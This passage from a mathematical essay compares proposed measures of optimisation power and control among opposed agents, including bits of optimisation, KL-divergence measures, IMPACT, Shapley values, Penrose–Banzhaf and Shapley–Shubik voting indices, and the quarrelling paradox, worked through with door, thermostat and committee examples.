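Yudkowsky's measure lacks several of these properties, partly because it uses only the ranking of outcomes. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. A guaranteed middle outcome scores 0.58 bits. An even chance of the best and the worst scores 0.79 bits, although its expected utility is 2 instead of 3.

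The first six properties together allow only measures of the form

(expected utility under q − expected utility under p) / s,

where s is a positive number that sets the unit. The proof has three steps. By the averaging property, the score must be the expected value of some number attached to each outcome. By monotonicity, these numbers must rank all gambles in the same order as u, and a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that they can differ from u only in their unit and zero point. Finally, the score must be zero when nothing changes, which fixes the zero point.

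So the six properties lead back to the change in expected utility. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel conclude that a measure with all six is unlikely to be interesting. This doesn't fully rule one out, because s can depend on p and u, and a clever choice of s might still be useful.

Requiring a measure to be zero when nothing changes causes a problem for opposed agents. In the tied room, the temperature is 20 degrees with both devices on and 20 with both off. If the default is that neither acts, the heater and the cooler both score zero, as if they were unplugged. Any two opponents that cancel each other out also score zero, however strong they are. In the original room, a measure with all six properties gives the heater 2/s and the cooler −2/s, although the cooler removed 8 degrees.

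If each agent's default is instead the outcome when the other acts alone, the scores are 10/s and 8/s. These are the sizes of the but-for contributions in a different unit, so measuring optimisation this way is equivalent to removing one agent at a time.

A commenter objected to both the zero property and monotonicity. Suppose someone who wants money could either take a menial job or get away with an armed robbery, and the job pays more. Under monotonicity, the job scores higher, even though the robbery is harder to pull off. The reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimisation. An opponent makes the same result harder to achieve without making it better, so a score that follows expected utility gives no credit for overcoming an opponent unless the default includes that opponent.

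MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had also tried to measure optimisation in bits while taking account of the sizes of the utilities. They weight each outcome's default probability by how much better that outcome is than the worst one, then calculate the fraction of the total that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. If the raiser's utility is the number shown and the lowerer's is minus that number, an 8 gives the raiser 0.28 bits and the lowerer 0.38.

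They rejected this version because it is sensitive to outcomes that can't happen. They say that adding an impossible, terrible outcome can bring the score arbitrarily close to zero, but their formula doesn't do this here. Adding an impossible outcome of minus a billion raises the raiser's score to 0.83, the same as under Yudkowsky's measure, because the other outcomes now have almost equal weights. The lowerer's score stays at 0.38 because the new outcome is its best one, not its worst. They were still right to reject the measure, because adding an impossible outcome changed which agent scores higher.

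### The least disturbance needed

Scott Garrabrant proposed a measure that gives up the averaging property. It begins with a way to measure how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of anyone's goals. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions,

D(p‖r) = Σ p(x) log₂[p(x)/r(x)],

which is zero if p and r are the same and grows as they become more different. The agent's score is the smallest D(p‖r) for any distribution r with at least as much expected utility as the one it brought about. If the agent turned the world upside down for an improvement that a small change could have produced, it gets credit only for the small change.

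When expected utility falls, the score is negative. Its size is the least disturbance needed to make the actual distribution as good as the default. The combined measure has the first five properties.

We can compare it with Yudkowsky's measure using the draughty door. The door opened with probability 0.1 with nobody there, 0.8 with the opener alone, 0.05 with the blocker alone and 0.4 with both. Yudkowsky's measure scores single outcomes, so we take the average. If the default is that neither acts, the opener scores log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits when the door opens and 0 when it stays shut. With both present, the opener's average is 0.4 × 3.32 = 1.33 bits.

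| | Default | Yudkowsky's measure: opener | Yudkowsky's measure: blocker | Garrabrant's measure: opener | Garrabrant's measure: blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughty door | Neither acts | 1.33 | 0.09 | +0.33 | −0.45 |
| Draughty door | The other acts alone | 1.73 | 1.39 | +0.48 | +0.48 |
| Faulty latch | Either of these | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |

The faulty latch opens with probability 0.4 whatever the two agents do, so Garrabrant's measure correctly gives both of them zero. Yudkowsky's measure gives each about half a bit, because each sometimes gets the outcome it wants by luck.

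In the draughty-door example, the choice of default matters more than the choice of measure. If the default is that neither agent acts, the blocker's score under Garrabrant's measure is negative, even though the blocker halved the chance of the door opening. This is because the score compares both agents acting with neither acting, and the blocker does worse when both act. The two agents' scores, +0.33 and −0.45, also don't sum to zero, even though the agents are wholly opposed, because D(p‖r) generally differs from D(r‖p).

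The result is stranger for the original door because it never opens unless someone pushes it. If the default is that neither agent acts, the opener scores 0.74 bits and the blocker scores minus infinity, since no finite disturbance measured this way can reduce a 0.4 chance of opening to exactly zero. If each agent's default is the other acting alone, the scores are a more sensible 0.74 and 1.32 bits. But they aren't parts of a fixed total, so there is no obvious reason to turn them into percentages.

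MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel themselves doubted whether the search was worthwhile. They thought utility might already be the right measure of optimisation, or that the right measure might need only a ranking, as Alex Altair had argued. They also suggested starting from a specific use for the measure rather than from an analogy with information theory.

### Dividing the variance instead

Another approach is to measure how much the outcome varies and how much of that variation comes from each agent. Stavrianos proposes such a measure, called IMPACT, in *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*. IMPACT depends on the actions an agent does take and how often it takes them, whereas POWER depends on the best action it could take.

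The definition uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows lead from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The IMPACT of a variable is

E[outcome | the variable and its direct causes] − E[outcome | its direct causes],

where E[outcome | …] is the expected outcome given what follows the bar. It shows how far the variable's value moves our expectation once we already know what led to it.

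Stavrianos gives three examples with fair coins. In the first, the reward is the number of heads. In the second, the players win if the number of heads is odd. In the third, a referee tosses a coin, everyone shouts the result, and everyone wins if it is heads. With two players, the figures are:

| Game | IMPACT of each player | IMPACT of the referee's coin | Sum of the variances of IMPACT | Variance of the outcome |
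|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting heads | +½ for heads, −½ for tails | – | ½ | ½ |
| Odd number of heads | 0 | – | 0 | ¼ |
| Shouting the result | 0 | +½ for heads, −½ for tails | ¼ | ¼ |

In the shouting game, the players have no IMPACT, even though they always win when they shout "heads". The referee's coin is a direct cause of what they shout, and once we know how it landed, knowing what they shouted gives us no further information about whether they win.

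In the game decided by whether the number of heads is odd, turning over either coin would always change the result. But seeing only one coin doesn't help predict who wins, because the other is equally likely to be heads or tails. If the two players want opposite results, this is matching pennies again, and both players have zero IMPACT even though each is decisive every time.

Stavrianos proves that the variances of all the variables' IMPACT never add up to more than the variance of the outcome. If we learn the variables one at a time, causes before effects, each one changes the expected outcome, and these changes add up to the difference between the actual outcome and our original expectation. The changes are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the outcome. A variable's IMPACT is its change averaged over everything except the variable and its direct causes, and averaging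 can't increase the variance.

Variance seems to give the agents a limited total to share, which bits didn't. Suppose that, in the original room, we switch each device on or off by tossing a separate coin. The heater's impact is then ±5 degrees, with a variance of 25, and the cooler's is ±4, with a variance of 16. These add up to the temperature's total variance of 41, so the heater accounts for 61 per cent of the variation and the cooler for 39. In the 24-degree variant, the variances are 30.25 and 12.25, and the total is 42.75. The remaining 0.25 comes from the interaction effect, which the method doesn't divide between the devices.

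But these are shares of the variation in temperature, not of any particular temperature. If the heater in the original room is on 90 per cent of the time, its variance falls from 25 to 9 and its share from 61 to 36 per cent, although it still adds as much heat whenever it is on. If it is always on, its share is zero. Squaring the effects also removes their signs, so the variances don't show that the devices push in opposite directions.

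The theorem implies that if two opposing agents hold the outcome constant, neither can have any IMPACT, because the outcome's variance is zero. Suppose that, in the tied room, the cooler comes on exactly when the heater does. The temperature is then always 20 degrees, and both devices score zero however powerful they are, just as they would if they never ran.

Agents that randomise well also have zero IMPACT. In the earlier example of a house with two doors, the opener's chance of getting in was 0.625 whichever door either person chose, so both have zero IMPACT, although the outcome has a variance of 0.23. Stavrianos shows that at any Nash equilibrium, no player's choice has any IMPACT on that player's own payoff, because otherwise the player would do better by making the good choices more often. When two agents are wholly opposed, each one's payoff determines the other's, so neither has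 any IMPACT on either payoff. Such agents can therefore score above zero only if at least one of them is playing less than perfectly.

Alex Turner suggested a link with the Shapley value, and Stavrianos came to suspect that one could rewrite the whole post in terms of it. The connection is close when there are two agents. When coin tosses control the devices in the 24-degree variant, the room is on average 11 degrees warmer with the heater on than off, and 7 degrees colder with the cooler on than off. These differences equal the Shapley shares of +11 and −7, because the other device is equally likely to be on or off in each case.

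The connection no longer holds with three agents. Suppose three coins start as tails, each of three people joins by turning one to heads, and the outcome is 1 if the number of heads is odd and 0 otherwise. The first person to join raises the outcome from 0 to 1, the second lowers it to 0 and the third raises it to 1 again, so each person's Shapley share is 1/3. If all three toss fair coins instead, each has zero IMPACT. The results differ because the Shapley formula gives every order of joining the same weight, while fair coins give every coalition the same weight.

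### Later proposals with several optimisers

One could replace variance with mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Chen and colleagues define an agent's influence in a team of language models as the mutual information between its message and the next agent's response, given everything that came before. In matching pennies, learning one player's choice gives us no information about the winner unless we already know the other player's choice, in which case it gives us 1 bit. The players' influence therefore adds up to either 0 or 2 bits, depending on whether we take the other player's choice as given, although the result contains only 1 bit.

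Mutual information also doesn't show whether an agent is working for or against you. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) calls it "sign-blind", since an agent that always does the opposite of what you want can be as predictable as one that always does what you want. The paper therefore keeps measures of information separate from measures of whether two agents' objectives agree. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) similarly separates alignment (how similar the players' preferences are) from capabilities (how good the players are at satisfying them). These measures help explain how well the people behind the agents fare, but they don't divide an outcome between the agents.

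*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores how well we can predict a variable by assuming that it serves some goal, not how much control it has over the outcome. A blocker that always leans on the door is equally predictable whether it keeps the door shut nine times out of ten or only once. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such score is objective, because it reflects how well a particular model fits the system. The paper recommends studying goal-directedness as something that emerges among several interacting agents, but this does not yet provide a way to divide control.

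*A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (2026) assigns every coalition a "free energy", roughly a measure of how badly its members' beliefs fit their observations, and defines each agent's share of influence as its Shapley value. The Shapley value again splits interaction effects equally among the agents involved. One of the paper's simulations used 50 interchangeable model neurons, which have equal shares by symmetry, so it doesn't test how the method would treat opponents.

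The proposal closest to a share of steering power comes from Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*. Two optimisers with opposite preferences act on the same state. If they would move it by Δ₁ and Δ₂, it moves by

ξΔ₁ + (1 − ξ)Δ₂,

where ξ, a number between 0 and 1, is the optimising power of one of them. Marks uses the formula to argue that each optimiser would prefer the other to have no influence, and doesn't explain how to find ξ. For the two controllers that pulled on one temperature, we could calculate such a weight from their strengths, as k₁/(k₁ + k₂). But that was possible only because we already knew how hard each one pulled.

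None of these proposals settles how to divide control over an outcome between opponents. A definition in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) helps to show why the outcome alone may not be enough to do so. It treats an optimiser as a rule that takes a goal and a power k and turns an initial probability distribution over outcomes into a new one. When k = 0 the distribution stays the same, and as k grows, probability concentrates on the best outcomes for that goal. One such rule multiplies each outcome's probability by e^(ku), where u is the outcome's utility, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

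Suppose two opposed agents with powers k₁ and k₂ both apply this rule, one with utility u and the other with −u. Their combined effect is to multiply each probability by e^((k₁ − k₂)u), so the result depends only on the difference between their powers. Opponents with powers of 100 and 99 produce the same distribution as opponents with powers of 1 and 0. Someone who knew the initial distribution and watched thousands of contests still couldn't tell from the outcomes which pair was competing, even though the weaker agent is almost as strong as its opponent in the first pair and does nothing in the second.

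## Testing the shares on quarrelling voters and divided agents

If the outcomes of a contest don't show how strong each side was, we can't check a proposed share of control against a known answer. But we can change the contest in a simple way and see whether the share responds sensibly. When agents are opposed, two useful changes are to make two agents always disagree and to count one agent as two. Committee votes suit the first change because their rules are exact and people have been measuring voting power since the 1940s.

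### Two measures of voting power

A voter is decisive if changing that voter's vote would change the result. In 1946 Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, based a measure of power on the chance of being decisive when everyone else votes at random. The American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented the idea in 1965, as Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, recount. With n voters, the Penrose–Banzhaf measure is

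(number of sets of other voters that lose without this voter and win with them) / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

A voter's Shapley–Shubik index, introduced in 1954, is their Shapley share when a set of voters is worth 1 if it can pass a bill and 0 if it can't. If voters join one at a time, the index equals the proportion of possible orders in which that voter's arrival turns a losing set into a winning one.

Suppose three voters, A, B and C, decide by majority. A is decisive when B and C disagree, which happens in two of the four ways they can vote, so A's Penrose–Banzhaf measure is 1/2. A's Shapley–Shubik index is 1/3. B and C get the same figures.

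The Shapley–Shubik indices always add up to 1, while the three Penrose–Banzhaf measures here add up to 1.5. Many researchers divide each Penrose–Banzhaf measure by their sum to get shares. Felsenthal and Machover object that this treats influence over a decision as a share of a fixed prize. For example, if a bill needs three yes votes from a committee of three, each voter is decisive only when both of the others vote yes, which has probability 1/4. If a fourth voter joins and the bill still needs three yes votes, an original voter is decisive when exactly two of the other three vote yes, which has probability 3/8. The original voter's influence has risen, but their normalised share has fallen from 1/3 to 1/4.

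### A pair that always disagrees

Now suppose A and B always vote against each other, while C still votes independently. A and B are each still decisive half the time, when the other two voters disagree. But C is now decisive in every vote, because A and B always tie.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being decisive, independent votes | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Chance of being decisive, A and B opposed | ½ | ½ | 1 |
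| Normalised share, independent votes | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Normalised share, A and B opposed | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of getting the result they voted for, independent votes | ¾ | ¾ | ¾ |
| Chance of getting the result they voted for, A and B opposed | ½ | ½ | 1 |

A's share has fallen only because C's influence has grown. Someone who saw only the shares might think A had become less able to change the result.

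We get ½ for A by assuming that B's vote would stay the same if A's changed. That is reasonable if each votes on the merits and whatever is good for one is bad for the other. If B waits for A to vote and then does the opposite, a change in A's vote changes B's as well. The two votes still cancel, so A has no influence.

The Numbers and Shapes blog post *Voting power (7)* gets the same three shares in a different way. Three parties have 49, 48 and 3 seats, and a bill needs 51, so any two parties can pass it. If the two large parties refuse to vote together, a bill can pass only when one of them votes with the small party. The normalised shares again go from a third each to 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Before normalisation, however, each large party's measure falls from 1/2 to 1/4, while the small party's stays at 1/2. In the committee, C gained influence and the opponents kept theirs.

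Another example in the post is an Australian Senate in which the government had 36 seats, Labor had 26, the Greens had 9, One Nation had 2 and three others had one each. Passing a bill took 39 votes. If Labor never votes with the government, and the Greens never vote with One Nation, Labor, the second-largest party, can gather at most 26 + 9 + 3 = 38 votes, so its share falls from 12 per cent to zero.

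Opposition can also make a voter more decisive. Suppose A, B and C always voted the same way. Nobody was ever decisive, because one changed vote would still have left a majority of two. If B now always votes against A, while C still votes with A, every vote is 2–1, and the chance of being decisive rises from 0 to 1 for both A and C.

Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes*, define decisiveness and success for any pattern of voting, including votes that are not independent. Success is the probability that the result matches one's vote. They show that a voter's success never rises when another voter turns against them, though decisiveness may. Decisiveness can also fall when a voter gains an ally. In one of their examples, a second voter starts copying the first, whose decisiveness drops from ¾ to ¼ while their success rises from 7/8 to 1.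 Laruelle and Valenciano see nothing paradoxical in this, since a voter with loyal supporters is less often needed. A high chance of being decisive may therefore be a sign of strong opposition.

### When quarrelling seems to pay

In the 1970s, the political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Marc Kilgour described a more troubling result, known as the quarrelling paradox. *Mathematics and Social Choice Theory*, a set of lecture notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gives a small example. A has three votes, B and C have two each, and a bill needs five. A can therefore pass a bill with either B or C, but B and C can't pass one without A.

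In four of the six orders of joining, A's arrival makes the coalition win, so the Shapley–Shubik indices of A, B and C are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Now suppose B and C quarrel and refuse to help pass a bill together. This rules out the two orders in which both join before A. In the remaining four, A makes the coalition win twice, and B and C once each.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik index, no quarrel | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
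| Shapley–Shubik index, B and C quarrel | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Normalised Penrose–Banzhaf, no quarrel | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Normalised Penrose–Banzhaf, B and C quarrel | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

B and C have each gained a larger share by refusing to work together. Brams took such results to mean that quarrelling can benefit the quarrellers. Brian Barry called this conclusion "manifestly absurd", because refusing to co-operate only takes options away. He compared an index that gives such results to a thermometer that doesn't rise in a flame, from which we learn something about the thermometer but nothing about heat. He also rejected the assumption that a committee's power adds up to one and can be fully divided among its members. Felsenthal and Machover agree with much of his case against the Shapley–Shubik index, but think he misunderstood Banzhaf's measure, which concerns influence.

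Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *A General Framework for a Class of Quarrels*, answer Barry by separating a voter's relative share from the voter's absolute power. In the example, B's support is essential to one winning coalition, the coalition of just A and B, both before and after the quarrel. A's support was essential to three winning coalitions before the quarrel and is essential to two after it. B's share therefore rises only because A has lost a way to pass a bill.

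The paradox also depends on how a quarrel is defined. Abizadeh and Vetta distinguish twelve kinds, based on three degrees of severity and two yes-or-no distinctions, one of which is whether the quarrel affects both parties alike. In the most severe quarrels, any coalition that contains both quarrellers loses. The voting rule is then no longer monotonic, meaning that an extra yes vote can defeat a bill. If A and C support a bill, B can defeat it by also voting yes. If we count this as influence, B's chance of being decisive doubles from ¼ to ½, and the quarrel really has given B a power, though an odd one. Abizadeh and Vetta argue that no measure could be expected to pass a test based on such quarrels.

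A milder quarrel removes only the benefit of acting together. A coalition containing both quarrellers wins if it would have won without one of them. In the example, A and B can pass a bill without C, so all three can still pass one together, and no voter's power changes. In the three-person majority committee, the same kind of quarrel between A and B stops them from passing a bill without C. Their Penrose–Banzhaf measures fall from ½ to ¼, and their Shapley–Shubik indices from 1/3 to 1/6. Abizadeh and Vetta prove that a weak, symmetric quarrel never raises the quarrellers' power on either classic measure.

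In *Strategic power indices*, Kóczy (2006) takes the opposite approach and asks what voters would do if they wanted larger normalised shares. Suppose four parties have 3, 3, 2 and 2 votes and a bill needs 6. If one small party refuses to join the two large ones, which can win without it, its share of the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index rises from 1/6 to 1/5, because the large parties no longer get credit for that three-party coalition. Kóczy shows that voters who care only about such shares would avoid every coalition that doesn't need them. Avoiding these coalitions may be good advice if the share is itself the prize, as when parties divide up ministries, but a party that wants to change the law gains nothing by it.

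Real quarrels can greatly reduce the quarrellers' power. HKUST models the contest for the Democratic vice-presidential nomination of 1956, which Estes Kefauver won. John F. Kennedy had about 45 per cent of the delegates, Kefauver 40 and Albert Gore, father of the later vice-president, 8. Kennedy and Kefauver were rivals, and Gore's supporters wouldn't have followed him to Kennedy. When the model excludes alliances between Kennedy and either man, Kennedy's modified Shapley–Shubik index is 6 per cent, while Kefauver and Gore get 31 per cent each. They are equal because Kefauver couldn't win without Gore, even with every uncommitted delegate.

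### Splitting the opener in two

At the original door, the blocker's Shapley share was −0.3 and the opener's was 0.7. Now suppose two people do the opener's work. When both openers push, the door opens with probability 1 if the blocker is away and 0.4 if the blocker leans, as before. Anyone outside the coalition stays idle and out of the doorway.

If it takes both openers to move the door, the blocker makes a difference only by joining last. This happens in two of the six orders, so the blocker's share is

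(2/6) × (−0.6) = −0.2.

The shares must add up to 0.4, so the openers have 0.6 between them, or 0.3 each.

If either opener is strong enough alone, and the second adds nothing, the blocker makes a difference unless it joins first. That leaves four of the six orders:

(4/6) × (−0.6) = −0.4.

The openers now have 0.8 between them. With m openers, the blocker's share is −0.6/(m + 1) if all of them are needed and −0.6m/(m + 1) if any one is enough.

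| Openers | Blocker's share | Openers' combined share |
|---|---|---|
| One | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Two, both needed | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Two, either enough | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Nine, all needed | −0.06 | 0.46 |
| Nine, any one enough | −0.54 | 0.94 |

In every row, the blocker leans equally hard and the door opens with probability 0.4. Weitze's attribution bounds for the blocker ran from −0.6 to 0, and we can get close to either end just by changing how many agents we count on the other side.

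Averaging over coalitions, as Penrose and Banzhaf did, solves half of the problem. For two opponents it gives the same figures as the Shapley share, 0.7 for the opener and −0.3 for the blocker. If we split the opener in two, each half gets 0.35, so the halves still add up to 0.7 whether opening the door takes both of them or just one. But the blocker's figure changes to −0.15 if both are needed and −0.45 if one is enough, so the three figures no longer add up to 0.4.

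*Annexations and Alliances* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2000) describes the same pattern in voting. If two voters merge, the Penrose–Banzhaf measure of the new bloc is the sum of theirs. In the three-person committee, A and B would form a bloc with a measure of ½ + ½ = 1. C, who still has one vote, would fall from ½ to 0. The rule doesn't extend to mergers of three or more, because the third voter's power may already have changed when the first two merged.

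Mergers can even reduce a group's share. In an example from HKUST, two voters have three votes each, three others have one each, and a bill needs five votes to pass. The small voters' Shapley–Shubik indices add up to 2/5. If the small voters form a bloc, there are three voters with three votes each, and any two can pass a bill, so the bloc gets only 1/3.

### What counts as one agent

If the two "openers" are one person's left and right hands, the change in the blocker's share is a fault, because the actual contest hasn't changed. Treating the hands as separate agents adds imaginary situations in which only one hand pushes, and the blocker's share then depends on how well the blocker would have done in those situations.

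If the openers are two people who each decide whether to come, the same situations are real possibilities. When the door needs both openers, either could keep it shut by staying at home, so the blocker is one of three people who could have kept it shut. When one opener is enough, only the blocker can keep it shut alone. The larger share of −0.4 reflects this difference, which is useful to know, but it doesn't measure how hard the blocker pushed.

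Bargaining makes the difference more concrete. Suppose the blocker gains 1 if the door stays shut and each opener gains ½ if it opens. Kohlberg and Neyman's formula, based on threat power, valued the blocker's position at 0.6 against a single opener. If the door needs two openers, the blocker and one of them can together keep it shut. The threat powers of the groups containing the blocker are then 0.2 for the blocker alone, 1 with either opener and 1 with both. The value of the blocker's position is their average, 0.73. It is higher because the blocker can now gain by paying one opener to stay at home, a deal it couldn't make with one of a single person's two hands. If either opener is enough to open the door, the threat power of the blocker with one opener drops to 0.6, and the average returns to 0.6.

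So the number of agents should depend on who makes the decisions, not on how many bodies or machines carry them out. Felsenthal and Machover point out that a voting bloc has no obvious interests of its own. They discuss a proposal to treat Italy, Spain, Greece and Portugal as one Mediterranean bloc in the European Council of Ministers. The four countries would still disagree on many bills, so they would need an internal rule for deciding the bloc's vote. Each country's influence would then depend on both that rule and the bloc's influence in the Council. Two openers with a common goal and a settled way of acting together can reasonably count as one agent, but if either might change sides, it is better to count two.

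Where the sides are clear, we can avoid the problem by calculating each side's share first and then dividing it among that side's members. The game theorist Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley value this way in 1977. The blocker then gets −0.3 however many openers there are, and two equal openers get 0.35 each. But somebody has to judge who is on which side, and a poor judgement makes the shares unreliable.

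The table below applies both tests to the main measures. In the quarrel test, B starts opposing A in the three-person committee, whose members had previously voted either independently or always unanimously. A measure fails if A's score rises in either case. In the regrouping test, a measure fails if the blocker's score changes when we split the opener.

The committee's scores are averages over many votes, and its Shapley share is the Shapley–Shubik index, which depends only on the voting rule. For threat power, a voter gains 1 when they get the result they wanted. For optimisation in bits, the default is an even chance that a bill passes in the committee example, and a door with nobody at it in the door example. For IMPACT, one common cause determines the unanimous votes, and each person at the door tosses a separate coin to decide whether to act.

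Security levels and optimisation in bits pass both tests, but for reasons that make them poor measures of control. A single voter can't guarantee anything in this committee, with or without a quarrel, and the blocker's security level would be the same at the door with the faulty latch. The blocker scores zero bits of optimisation because the door would stay shut if nobody touched it.

| Measure | A's score after independent votes | A's score after unanimous votes | Quarrel test | Blocker's score with one opener / both needed / either enough | Regrouping test |
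|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for contribution, goal sensitivity (sizes) | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 → 1 | Fails | 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.6 | Passes |
| Shapley share | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.33 → 0.33 | Passes | −0.3 / −0.2 / −0.4 | Fails |
| Degree of responsibility | 0.63 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 1 | Fails | 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.6 | Passes |
| Security level | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | Passes | 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.6 | Passes |
| Value based on threat power | 0.75 → 0.58 | 1 → 0.83 | Passes | 0.6 / 0.73 / 0.6 | Fails |
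| Optimisation in bits | 0.75 → 0.5 | 1 → 1 | Passes | 0 / 0 / 0 | Passes |
| Variance of IMPACT | 0.063 → 0 | 0 → 0 | Passes | 0.023 / 0.006 / 0.051 | Fails |
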